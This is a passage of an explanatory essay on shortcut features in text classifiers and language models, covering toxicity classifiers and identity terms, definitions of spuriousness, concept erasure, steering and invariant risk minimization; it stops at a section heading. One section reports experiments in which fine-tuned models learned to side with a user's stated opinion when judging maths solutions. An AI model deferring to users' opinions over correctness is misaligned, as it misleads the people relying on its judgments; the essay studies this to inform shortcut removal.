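# Shortcut Features That Are Also Valid Predictors, and the Cost of Removing Them from Language Models

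## Shortcuts, and the case for removing them

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that a model relies on even though it predicts the right answer only in some contexts. A language model's shortcut may be a single word, a page layout, or an opinion the user states. Developers can remove a shortcut by changing how they train the model, editing the input text, or altering the numbers the model computes as it runs. But many shortcuts carry real information in the contexts where they hold, so removing one can make the model perform worse there.

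### A toxicity classifier

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier from Jigsaw, a technology incubator owned by Google's parent company. The classifier learned to detect toxic comments from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, each of which human raters had marked as toxic or non-toxic. "Toxic" meant rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Early versions of the classifier gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score.

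The reason is in the training data, where the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. A comment with the word was therefore six times as likely to be toxic as an average comment. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test sample, then about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic.

The word "gay" misleads the classifier in "I am a gay man", but it is evidence for the correct label in "I hate all gay people", which follows one of the templates Dixon and colleagues used for testing. Identity terms matter even more in the narrower task of detecting hate speech, which *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines as abuse that targets a protected group, or people for belonging to one. Its test suite counts "[IDENTITY] are scum" as hateful when the placeholder is filled with the name of a protected group, but counts "Artists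 are parasites to our society" as not hateful. Nobody could apply the definition without the name of the group.

The suite also shows that a system can either flag harmless statements as hateful or miss hateful ones. One classifier built on BERT, an earlier language model, correctly classified only 20.6% of neutral statements such as "I live with two [IDENTITY]". SiftNinja, a commercial product, classified all of them correctly but recognised just 7.9% of explicitly hateful statements such as "I hate [IDENTITY]".

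Commercial services still had the problem years later. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five of them in 2024. In one set of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's moderation service flagged 385. Such behaviour may come from labelled data like HateXplain, a collection of posts with human labels. According to the same audit, 85% of the HateXplain sentences containing the neutral identity terms under study were labelled "hate speech". Jigsaw's own service, Perspective API, handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, and it will close on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Platforms are now turning to large language models for moderation.

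### Features, labels and environments

A feature is any property of an input that a model could use, such as the presence of a word or the length of a comment. The label is the right answer for that input, here "toxic" or "non-toxic". An environment is a source or setting of data within which the relation between features and labels stays fixed. Wikipedia's discussion pages could be one environment and a support forum for gay teenagers another. On the forum, the word "gay" would probably be of very little use in predicting toxicity. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it is used on. Moving the Wikipedia classifier to the support forum would produce one.

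Core features are those that determine the right answer in every context under consideration. For toxicity, they would be something like whether the comment attacks or demeans someone, which is much harder to compute than whether it contains a given word. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) use a more practical definition for image classifiers. They define core features as those that predict the label on clean data, where the shortcut is uncorrelated with the label. They can build such data because they plant the shortcut themselves. In one experiment, they blend a small handwritten digit into the corner of each photograph, and the digit usually matches the photograph's class.

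That digit is an irrelevant feature, meaning that changing it never changes the right answer. A photograph of a ship shows a ship whatever digit is in the corner. The word "gay" in a comment is a context-dependent feature, meaning that it affects the right answer in a way that depends on the rest of the comment or on the setting. Models can use both kinds as shortcuts, and research on shortcuts often treats them alike.

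A simple equation gives the size of a shortcut's contribution. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, split a text into a shortcut with value s and the content relevant to the label. For a model that has learned its training data perfectly, they show that

log-odds of the label = log-odds from the relevant content + λ(s)

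where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), and λ(s) is the logarithm of how much more common s is among training examples with the label than among those without it. On the Wikipedia figures, and again assuming that 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, the word "gay" is about 13 times as common in toxic comments as in non-toxic ones. Its λ is therefore about 2.5, and its presence multiplies the odds of toxicity by 13 whatever else the comment contains. On the support forum the true value might be near zero, and the classifier would still add 2.5.

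An invariant predictor uses only relations that stay the same across environments. The best invariant predictor keeps the first term of this equation and drops λ(s). The derivation assumes that the shortcut and the relevant content vary independently among texts with the same label. This is reasonable when the shortcut is a stray remark at the end of a text, but less so when it is the name of a group, because in "[IDENTITY] are scum" the name is part of what makes the sentence hate speech.

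### Shortcuts in recent language models

Larger models still have this problem. Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six open models, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, to judge whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct. They added a user's opinion to the end of each problem, such as "I think this solution is correct". During training, one of the possible opinions appeared with 95% of the solutions that had one label and 5% of those that had the other. They swapped these percentages in the test.

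They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the swapped test the models averaged 0.06 to 0.08, so they nearly always ranked incorrect solutions above correct ones. Models fine-tuned on data in which the opinion carried no information reached 0.69 or 0.79, depending on the training method, so the task was within their ability. Models without any fine-tuning scored 0.11 on the swapped test, so they had evidently already learned to side with the user.

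Commercial models of early 2026 had shortcuts that nobody had planted. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, report that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 5+8=13, called the sum incorrect and then gave 5+8=13 as the correct answer. They traced similar errors in Tülu 3, an open model, to its published training data. About 250 training examples taught Tülu 3 to reject questions with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The finished model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. It had learned to reject questions based on their form, which reliably predicted a false premise within those examples.

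In another experiment, they reformatted 1,500 logical reasoning questions to match the layout of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, without changing the content. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, a comparison model with different training data, barely changed. Short answers suit data extraction, so this layout was also a useful cue in the setting where the model learned it.

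Content moderation is a harder case because the cue, a slur, can express pride in one post and contempt in another. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight moderation systems and general language models, most of them a generation or more old, on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted communities have partly reclaimed. Agreement with annotators from those communities ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

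### Finding and removing a direction

Some removal methods work on the text. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, found that a toxicity classifier treated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as non-toxic. One of their remedies, called blindness, keeps the classifier from seeing which identity a comment names. Other methods work inside the model, and explaining them requires a little geometry.

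At each layer, a language model turns its input into a list of numbers called activations. This list, or vector, is the model's representation of the input at that layer. Real representations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show what removal does. Suppose the first number is 1 if a comment mentions gay people and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the comment is hostile and 0 otherwise. Each comment is then a point on a graph, with the first number on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis.

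| Comment | Original point | Point after removing the horizontal direction |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a gay man" | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| "I am a tall man" | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| "I hate all gay people" | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| "I hate all cocktails" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The operation in the last column is a projection, which moves every point horizontally onto the vertical axis. "I am a gay man" and "I am a tall man" land on the same point, so later layers can only treat them alike, as the developer wanted. The two hostile comments also coincide with each other. If h is the representation and u is a vector of length 1 along the unwanted direction, the projection replaces h with h − (h·u)u, where h·u measures how far h extends along u.

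The two directions on the sheet of paper meet at a right angle, unlike those in a real model, so the projection leaves hostility intact. If hostility instead pointed up and to the right, along (0.6, 0.8), the same projection would reduce it to (0, 0.8), shortening it by a fifth.

In a real model, researchers first have to find the direction. A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept from the representation. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. It learns the weights from labelled examples, and those weights define a direction. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compares probes with an even simpler method, difference in means, which subtracts the average representation of texts without the concept from the average representation of texts with it. The comparison used 144 examples per concept. Concept erasure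 means transforming representations so that a chosen concept can no longer be predicted from them, and projecting out a probe's direction is one of its simplest forms.

To get more of a concept through steering, the developer adds a multiple of a direction, called a steering vector, to the representation while the model runs. Subtracting it gives less of the concept. On the sheet of paper, subtracting (1, 0) moves "I am a gay man" to (0, 0), but it also moves "I am a tall man" to (−1, 0). Every point shifts by the same amount, so the distances between comments stay the same at that layer, whereas a projection eliminates distances along the direction it removes.

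A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labelled examples. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A training penalty keeps most of the directions inactive for any given input. An automatic procedure usually attaches a description to each direction, such as "mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge". Researchers also call these directions features, although they are parts of the model's representation and the description may not match exactly what activates them. Ablating such a feature means setting its strength to zero, which has no effect on inputs where it was already inactive.

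### The argument for removal

Written out in full, the case for removing a shortcut needs five premises.

1. The feature's link to the right answer fails in some contexts.
2. Those contexts occur often enough in use to matter.
3. The remaining features suffice for the right answer.
4. The edit removes that feature and nothing else.
5. The model cannot use the feature selectively, relying on it where it holds and ignoring it where it fails.

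The conclusion is that developers should remove the feature everywhere.

For the toxicity classifier, the evidence for premise 1 is the sentence "I am a gay man". As "Features that are necessary but not sufficient" explains, the implications of such a failure for a feature depend on whether the feature was ever meant to settle the answer alone. Premise 2 is about frequencies. Harmless uses of "gay" would be common on a support forum but might be rare on a forum full of abuse. "Whether distribution-shift benchmarks favour dropping unstable features" covers the evidence from data that differ from the training data in realistic ways.

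Premise 3 is that a classifier without the identity term could still recognise abuse from the rest of the comment. "What invariant prediction gives up" tests this in theory, and "Why removing a redundant feature can still lower accuracy" tests it in trained models, including classifiers that had their identity terms removed.

A developer wants to change the model's behaviour in contexts where the shortcut misleads (the target effect) without worsening performance where the feature was valid or on unrelated behaviour (collateral loss). Premise 4 is that the tools cause no damage to other features, such as the shortened hostility direction on the sheet of paper. "What concept erasure removes along with the concept" and "Side effects of steering and feature ablation in language models" cover the tests of this premise.

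The conclusion does not follow without premise 5, which is easy to overlook. If a model could learn to count "gay" as evidence in a hostile comment and disregard it in a friendly one, a developer could correct the errors and keep the information. "Using a feature only where it holds" covers methods that attempt this.

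## Features that are necessary but not sufficient

Premise 1 is that the shortcut's link to the right answer fails in some contexts. The word "gay" meets this condition because it appears in harmless comments as well as toxic ones. The word "not" also meets it, since its presence doesn't show whether a sentence is true, but a reader who skipped it would misunderstand many sentences.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022) argue in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that researchers use "spurious" for both irrelevant and context-dependent features. They separate the two with probabilities from the theory of causation. One is the probability that the answer would change without the feature, and the other is the probability that the feature is enough to produce the answer.

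### Two probabilities

Most of their examples come from natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral").

Let xᵢ be the value of the feature in a text, x₋ᵢ the rest of the text and y the right answer. Y(Xᵢ = x) is the counterfactual label, meaning the answer that would be right if someone set the feature to x and left everything else alone. The probability of necessity is

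PN = p( Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y = y )

To find it, take an example that has both the feature and the label, replace the feature with something else that fits, and ask how likely the label is to change. The probability of sufficiency is

PS = p( Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y ≠ y )

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is how likely the label is to appear when someone adds the feature to an example that has neither the feature nor the label. PS and the probability of necessity (PN) each describe a single context, and averaging each over contexts gives one value for the feature.

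Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS and call a feature spurious if this is above zero. A feature is therefore non-spurious only if it produces the label in every context. They admit that this may be too strict for language, where context can alter the effect of almost any feature. Adding "the movie is brilliant" to a neutral review will nearly always make it positive, but it won't if the review attributes the opinion to a critic who is always wrong. They suggest that a feature with high PS can be considered non-spurious in practice.

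This definition quantifies premise 1. Premise 1 is therefore true of nearly every feature in language and gives little reason to remove any particular one. PN is more useful for deciding which features to remove. An irrelevant feature has low PN and low PS, so the right answer does not depend on it, whereas a context-dependent feature typically has high PN and low PS.

### A film title, "not" and word overlap

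Replacing the title in a positive review of *Titanic* with *Ip Man* leaves the review positive, so the title's probability of necessity (PN) is 0. Putting "Titanic" into a negative review of another film leaves that review negative, so the title's probability of sufficiency (PS) is also 0 and its spuriousness is 1. A model could still learn that the title predicts praise, for instance if the training reviews came from a search engine that favours good reviews of famous films. The title does matter in unusual cases such as "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", where the sentiment depends entirely on it.

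The word "not" can be necessary for a contradiction without being sufficient. One of the paper's premises is "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts it. Replacing "not" with "probably" removes the contradiction, so PN is close to 1 in this context. PS depends on how often inserting "not" into a pair that is not a contradiction makes it one. "The dog is asleep in the kitchen" entails "The dog is asleep", and inserting "not" into that hypothesis produces a contradiction. But the same premise is neutral toward "The dog is brown", and it stays neutral when "not" is inserted. If entailed and neutral pairs were equally common and always behaved like this, the PS of "not" for contradiction would be 0.5, and so would its spuriousness.

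PN also varies with context. Joshi and colleagues give the premise "The woman was happy" and a hypothesis in which the woman angrily remarks that something will not work. The contradiction comes from "angrily", so it would remain if "not" were deleted.

Word overlap is the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Joshi and colleagues list four changes to this hypothesis that reduce the overlap:

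| Changed hypothesis | Right answer |
|---|---|
| "The teacher paid the doctor" | neutral |
| "The actor liked the doctor" | neutral |
| "The actor paid the guard" | neutral |
| "An actor paid the doctor" | entailment |

If the four changes were equally likely, PN would be 0.75. PS is well below 1 because "The doctor paid the actor" also takes all its words from the premise but does not follow from it.

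Overlap is a more debatable case than "not". Lowering the overlap requires changing a word, which usually changes the meaning too. But if the replacement is a synonym, such as "physician" for "doctor", the overlap falls and the answer stays the same. The PN of overlap therefore depends on which replacements count. Joshi and colleagues use random words that fit the sentence, and these are rarely synonyms. A sceptic could reply that the answer depends on the meanings of the words, and that overlap merely accompanies those meanings.

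To estimate PN, they had a language model fill in the blank left by removing the feature from 20 randomly chosen examples, then labelled the results themselves. The estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for overlap and 0 for a planted "!!" at the end of the hypothesis. The sample is small, and they don't estimate PS for the same features. The method is also labour-intensive, because a person has to read every altered example. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (2024) applies the same probabilities to the numbers in a classifier's last layer instead of to words.

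### Experiments on RoBERTa-large

The experiments in the 2022 paper mostly use RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, fine-tuned on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from ten genres of English. Joshi and colleagues first tested how much the model relied on word overlap, and the result depended on the test set. One was HANS, in which every hypothesis takes all its words from the premise but only half of the hypotheses follow from it. The other was the MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise.

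| Model | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | MNLI high overlap, entailed | MNLI high overlap, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

A model that equated overlap with entailment would fail the non-entailed pairs in both MNLI and HANS. RoBERTa-large got 93.6% of these pairs right in MNLI and 56.2% in HANS. The HANS pairs often depend on the passive voice or on words like "probably", which are rare in MNLI. Part of the failure on HANS therefore seems to occur because the model hasn't learned the grammar, and removing overlap from the model would not teach it the passive voice.

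They next trained models on data in which overlap carried no information about the label. They trained one model only on pairs with high overlap, with the labels in equal proportions, and tested it on pairs in which under 20% of the hypothesis's words came from the premise. It did poorly, especially on the entailed pairs. When they repeated the test with the "!!", accuracy hardly depended on which group the model had trained on.

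Their explanation is that pairs with high and low overlap require different knowledge. A model needs to know that "whole" and "entire" are synonyms to infer that a cold spell lasting "the whole week" also lasted "the entire week", but it needs to know some geography to infer that a man who lives in northern Canada stays in a cold place. This is plausible, but the test is severe because the model had seen no low-overlap pairs, whereas ordinary balancing would keep some pairs of each kind.

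The erasure experiment is the most directly relevant to removal. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on balanced data, then applied iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a linear probe for a feature and projects out the direction it finds (see "What concept erasure removes along with the concept"). After around 300 rounds, the probe could no longer predict overlap well. At about the same point, the model's accuracy dropped sharply on high-overlap pairs that were not entailed, where the shortcut misleads. Average accuracy over all pairs also fell, but less. Erasing the "!!" had no significant effect on accuracy.

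If overlap had been a dispensable cue, erasing it should have helped on exactly those pairs, or at least done no harm. The result therefore partly answers the sceptic about synonyms, since the trained model seemed to depend on something connected to overlap. However, if each round removes one direction, 300 rounds remove nearly a third of the representation's 1,024 dimensions, and some of the damage may be unrelated to overlap. The "!!" run is a good control only if it removed about as many dimensions. The negation results were less clear-cut, with accuracy holding up for much longer before it dropped suddenly.

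Balanced training, by contrast, left overlap in the representation. Joshi and colleagues measured how much the representation compresses a description of the feature, where a higher number means the feature is easier to extract. The figure for overlap was 3.5 after ordinary training and 3.6 after balanced training, while the figure for the "!!" fell from 47.6 to 10.2.

An artificial task shows why a model might keep a feature that doesn't predict the label on its own. Each input is a sequence of ten symbols, and the label depends on whether the first two match, except that a 2 anywhere in the sequence reverses it. In balanced data, the presence of a 2 doesn't predict the label by itself, but removing it flips the label, so its probability of necessity (PN) is high. Small networks trained on this task kept the 2 easy to extract at every strength of correlation between the 2 and the label,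 including zero. In a version where the 2 had no effect on the label, it became harder to extract as the correlation weakened.

### Newer models

Small models still show the overlap problem with standard training. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT-base scored 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on the HANS pairs that have full overlap without entailment. A training method that gives less weight to examples a shortcut already predicts raised the HANS score to 54.3%, though results varied widely between runs, and lowered the MNLI score by less than a point. The method does not erase anything from the representation.

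Large models had mostly got past this test by 2024. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 got the same kind of HANS pairs all right without any worked examples. But it scored 73.5% on non-entailed pairs in which the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise. For example, "The authors in front of the senators contacted the artists" does not entail "The senators contacted the artists."

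GPT-4 had more trouble with negation. Yuan and colleagues took ordinary MNLI pairs and appended to the hypothesis a true statement that doesn't affect the answer, such as "and green is not red". Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. Some of the drop was probably due to the strangeness of the text, because adding phrases like "and red is red" five times, with no negation, lowered accuracy to 67.4%. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step after seeing some examples raised accuracy with negation to 67.3%. Deleting every "not" would fix this problem but create another, because the word decides the answer in sentences like "The differential will not grow".

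Worked examples in the prompt had opposite effects in two studies. When Yuan and colleagues gave Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters three examples, it labelled nearly every high-overlap pair as entailed and got only 3.6% of the non-entailed ones right. But Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found that Llama 3.1 and Mistral models did poorly on HANS without examples and much better with them. The difference may be due to the source of the examples, since Yuan and colleagues took theirs from MNLI, while Madaan and colleagues apparently took theirs from the benchmark under test. Madaan and colleagues also read 40 of the MNLI answers marked wrong for the largest Llama 3.1 model, and found some ambiguity about the right label in every case.

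On *JustLogic* (2025), a deductive reasoning test since updated with newer models, a crude rule based on overlap and negation scores 71.8%. The score of the strongest model, GPT-5.5, barely depended on this shortcut, and its lead over Llama 3 70B widened from 24.2 to 34.1 points when the models were rescored only on questions where the overlap rule cannot help.

Nobody appears to have repeated the overlap-erasure experiment on a large generative model, and models that now solve HANS may store overlap and negation quite differently from RoBERTa-large.

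### What "spurious" means

Joshi and colleagues were entering a dispute. A year earlier, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, had proposed that in a language understanding task every correlation between a single feature and the label is spurious. For a task with two labels, they require

p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature i

Their example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It usually accompanies praise, but a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone, because it could be negated or sarcastic. They accept that the word helps classify reviews accurately, and consider it a problem only if the aim is to build, or test for, a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. So even on the strictest view, whether to exclude the word depends on the purpose.

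They also offer a simple model of how such correlations arise. Someone writing examples draws a candidate from balanced data and, if it combines "amazing" with a negative label, discards it with probability r and draws again. Of the remaining examples with "amazing", the share with a positive label is 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds when r is 0.5. Collecting more examples in the same way does not bring the share back to a half.

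More data does make small imbalances easier to detect. The test statistic is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p̂ is the observed share of examples with the word that have a given label, p₀ is the share expected by chance and n is the number of examples with the word. If 55% of the examples with a word are positive and chance is 50%, z is 1 for 100 examples and 10 for 10,000. On SNLI, an inference dataset written by crowdworkers, the test picked out a very large number of words. The two strongest signs of a neutral pair were "for" and "to".

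A criterion that counts "for" and "to" as spurious is not much help in deciding what to remove. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) extends the reasoning from single words to some combinations of words, on the grounds that a model that can exploit the words can also exploit the combinations. Taken far enough, this reasoning would count "not good" as spurious, even though a model should learn such combinations.

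Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from interventions instead of correlations. Let Z be information that should not influence the prediction, and X(z) the text as it would have been had Z taken the value z. Counterfactual invariance to Z means that the output of a predictor f stays the same whichever value Z takes:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

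For example, a sentiment classifier should give the same output for "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food". The definition assumes that Z should not matter, which someone has to decide beforehand.

An example from Veitch and colleagues shows how hard it can be to decide whether a correlation is spurious. A model predicts how many readers will mark a product review as helpful, and changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes its prediction. Book reviews may tend to be positive, and book buyers may click "helpful" more often, in which case the correlation is irrelevant to shoes. But an enthusiastic reviewer may also write a longer and more detailed review, which really is more helpful. They leave the analyst to judge which of these dependencies is spurious in a given application. They also warn that the right training penalty depends on how the correlation arose, and that the wrong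 one may discard more information than necessary.

In *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022), Eisenstein compared the two criteria using a miniature language. Every sentence in it has a subject, a verb phrase that may be negated, and an adjective. The sentiment depends only on the verb phrase and the adjective.

Suppose first that reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi. The grammar produces positive pizza sentences and negative sushi sentences with probability (1 + α)/4 each, and the other two combinations with probability (1 − α)/4 each. If α is 0.5, then 75% of pizza sentences are positive. The word "pizza" is informative, so it fails the test of Gardner and colleagues. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes a sentence's sentiment, so the label is counterfactually invariant to it.

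The reverse can happen too. Let β be the probability that a sentence avoids negation, whatever its sentiment.

| Sentence | Sentiment | Share if β = 0.5 | Share if β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The pizza is delicious" | positive | 25% | 45% |
| "The pizza isn't disappointing" | positive | 25% | 5% |
| "The pizza is disappointing" | negative | 25% | 45% |
| "The pizza isn't delicious" | negative | 25% | 5% |

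When β is 0.5, half the sentences containing "delicious" are positive, and so are half of those containing "isn't". Neither word alone predicts sentiment, so both pass Gardner and colleagues' test. Yet swapping "is" for "isn't" flips the sentiment every time. When β is 0.9, which is closer to ordinary speech, 90% of the sentences containing "delicious" are positive. The word now fails the test because people affirm more often than they negate, not because the data is flawed.

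So neither criterion implies the other. Eisenstein recommends concentrating on features that are informative even though the label is invariant to them, like "pizza" here. Finding them takes knowledge of the subject, because "pizza" and "delicious" have the same correlation with the label. Joshi and colleagues argue that neither criterion suits features with high PN, such as "not". The right answer depends on "not", so a model forced to ignore the word would inevitably get some sentences wrong.

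The dispute may be partly about what "spurious" means. Bell and Wang (2024) read 287 papers for *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* and found four different complaints behind the label. The most common, in 44% of the papers, was that a correlation does not generalise to new data. In 36% the complaint was that the feature is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that using it does harm, and in 18% that a human would not use it. A paper could contain more than one complaint. Only 12 papers relied on a causal definition, which is the standard meaning in statistics.

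Only some of these complaints apply to the word "gay" in a toxicity classifier. The word is relevant, at least for hate speech, and human moderators use it. Its correlation with toxicity holds on some sites and probably not on others. Bell and Wang note that online abuse of minorities is a stable fact, so the correlation isn't spurious in the statistical sense, even though relying on it does harm. One person could call the feature spurious because it does harm, another could disagree because the correlation is real, and both could be right.

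### Group membership

Group membership is one of the hardest features to classify. It should make no difference in most decisions about jobs or loans, so its probability of necessity (PN) should be zero there, but in some decisions the right answer depends on it. For example, a synagogue may require its rabbi to be Jewish. Stanford HAI's *AI's Fairness Problem* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini advised that a synagogue had to treat Catholic applicants for the post the same as Jewish ones.

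Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, built a test for both kinds of case. They sort questions about groups into three types. Descriptive questions have factual answers, and normative questions depend on values. Correlation questions, such as how a model completes "The woman worked as", leave open whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it ought to be. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model that ignored group differences could pass 32 of them. More than half were of the correlation type.

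Their own suite leaves out correlation questions, as too vague for the purpose, and has eight scenarios with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each.

| Type | Scenario | What the questions ask |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Religion | Which country had a higher share of Christians |
| Descriptive | Occupation | Which group is overrepresented in a job |
| Descriptive | Law | When US law allows employers and others to treat groups differently |
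| Descriptive | Asylum | Which religious group has the better claim of persecution |
| Normative | Assumptions | Which of two assumptions about people is more harmful |
| Normative | Phrases | Which of two phrases about groups is more harmful |
| Normative | Affirmative action | Which group needs more effort to raise its representation |
| Normative | Cultural appropriation | Who should avoid wearing or doing something |

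The 16,000 questions are divided among scenarios. In each scenario, half the questions require the model to distinguish between two groups, and half require it to treat them alike. The first score, DiffAware, is the fraction of the difference questions on which the model picks the correct group. The second, CtxtAware, measures how often the model is right to draw a distinction. It is the number of those correct picks divided by the sum of that number and the number of equal-treatment questions on which the model distinguished between the groups.

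Suppose a model picks the correct group on 600 of 1,000 difference questions and wrongly draws a distinction on 200 of 1,000 equal-treatment questions. Its DiffAware is 0.6 and its CtxtAware is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75. Random guessing scores a third on both. A model that always treats groups alike scores 0 on DiffAware.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 families in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness benchmarks, but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models tended to score higher on CtxtAware, but capability had no clear relation to DiffAware. These models are now old, and current ones may do better. The multiple-choice format also differs from ordinary use, and half the scenarios are specific to the United States.

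They then added four debiasing prompts to three of the larger models. In one, they told the model that it was illegal to take any protected characteristic into account. Such a prompt is a crude way to remove a feature everywhere, since the instruction to disregard group membership applies to every question. DiffAware fell in nearly every case, and most on the normative scenarios.

After the prompt, some descriptive answers changed from right to wrong. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither sex was. The asylum questions were an exception, perhaps because the prompt led models to grant one group's claim where they had earlier denied both. Prompts that encouraged attention to differences could raise DiffAware, but they lowered CtxtAware.

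### Why data cannot settle the normative cases

The definition of PN depends on the counterfactual label, the answer that would be right after the change. For a descriptive question, that answer depends on facts that can be looked up outside the dataset. An employment survey shows which groups are overrepresented in an occupation, and court rulings show whom a synagogue may hire, though that can change with the law.

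No fact settles the answer to a normative question. In one question from Wang and colleagues' benchmark, two men arrive at a lawyer's office, one with a new briefcase and the other in a wheelchair. The model has to say which man it would be more harmful to assume was unable to understand the discussion. The benchmark's answer is the man in the wheelchair, because Wang and colleagues hold that assumptions in line with a stereotype do more harm. This makes the wheelchair necessary to the answer, but someone who thought both assumptions were equally insulting would consider it irrelevant. The two sides could agree on every statistic about disability and still disagree about this. Labelling more examples would not resolve the disagreement, because each side's dataset would just record that side's view more precisely.

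Polling many people would not solve the problem, because someone has to decide whose votes count. Chance and Chang, for instance, compared moderation systems with annotators from the communities the slurs target. A different panel could have produced different right answers for the same posts.

Bell and Wang make a similar point about image generators. Most nurses are women, and most chief executives of large American companies are men. A generator that draws them that way reproduces a real pattern, but critics can still fairly accuse it of reinforcing stereotypes. Knowing the proportions isn't enough to decide whether a picture of "a nurse" should follow them.

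Wang and colleagues therefore let users pick the normative scenarios whose values they share, and advise against averaging scores across all eight. A developer who wants to remove a group term from a model has to choose which values to apply before measuring the effect. If the model stops distinguishing between the wheelchair and the briefcase, that change is collateral loss under the benchmark's view of harm but the intended effect under the other view.

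## What invariant prediction gives up

Premise 3 is that the features left after removing a shortcut are enough to find the right answer. The standard examples in research on invariant prediction are a good first test of this premise because they are simple enough that we can calculate exactly what a model loses. An invariant predictor keeps working when unstable relations change, but it is less accurate where those relations would have helped.

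### Invariant risk minimization

Ordinary training pools all the data and minimises the average error, so the model learns any correlation that lowers it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) proposed keeping the data from each environment separate and looking for relations that hold in all of them. The developer needs environments in which the shortcut's strength differs, but doesn't have to name the shortcut.

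The model has two parts. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction, so the whole predictor is w∘Φ. Let Rᵉ be the average loss in environment e. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) solves this problem:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

provided that, for every training environment e, no other classifier w̄ gives a lower Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ)

The problem has two levels. The inner level checks whether a single classifier, using the features from Φ, is the best one in every environment. The outer level chooses the combination of Φ and classifier with the lowest total loss from those that pass. If Φ includes a feature whose relation to the label varies between environments, the best classifier will usually vary too, and Φ will fail the check.

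Each check is a training problem in itself, so the exact version is very hard to solve. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the check with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1:

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ] over Φ, with the gradient taken at w = 1

Φ now produces the prediction itself, and w is just a number that multiplies it. The gradient ∇w measures how quickly the loss in environment e would change if w moved away from 1. A gradient of zero means that scaling all the predictions up or down would not improve them in that environment. The developer chooses λ, the weight of the penalty, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary training. (This λ is unrelated to the λ(s) that measured a shortcut's contribution to the log-odds.)

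### The coloured digits

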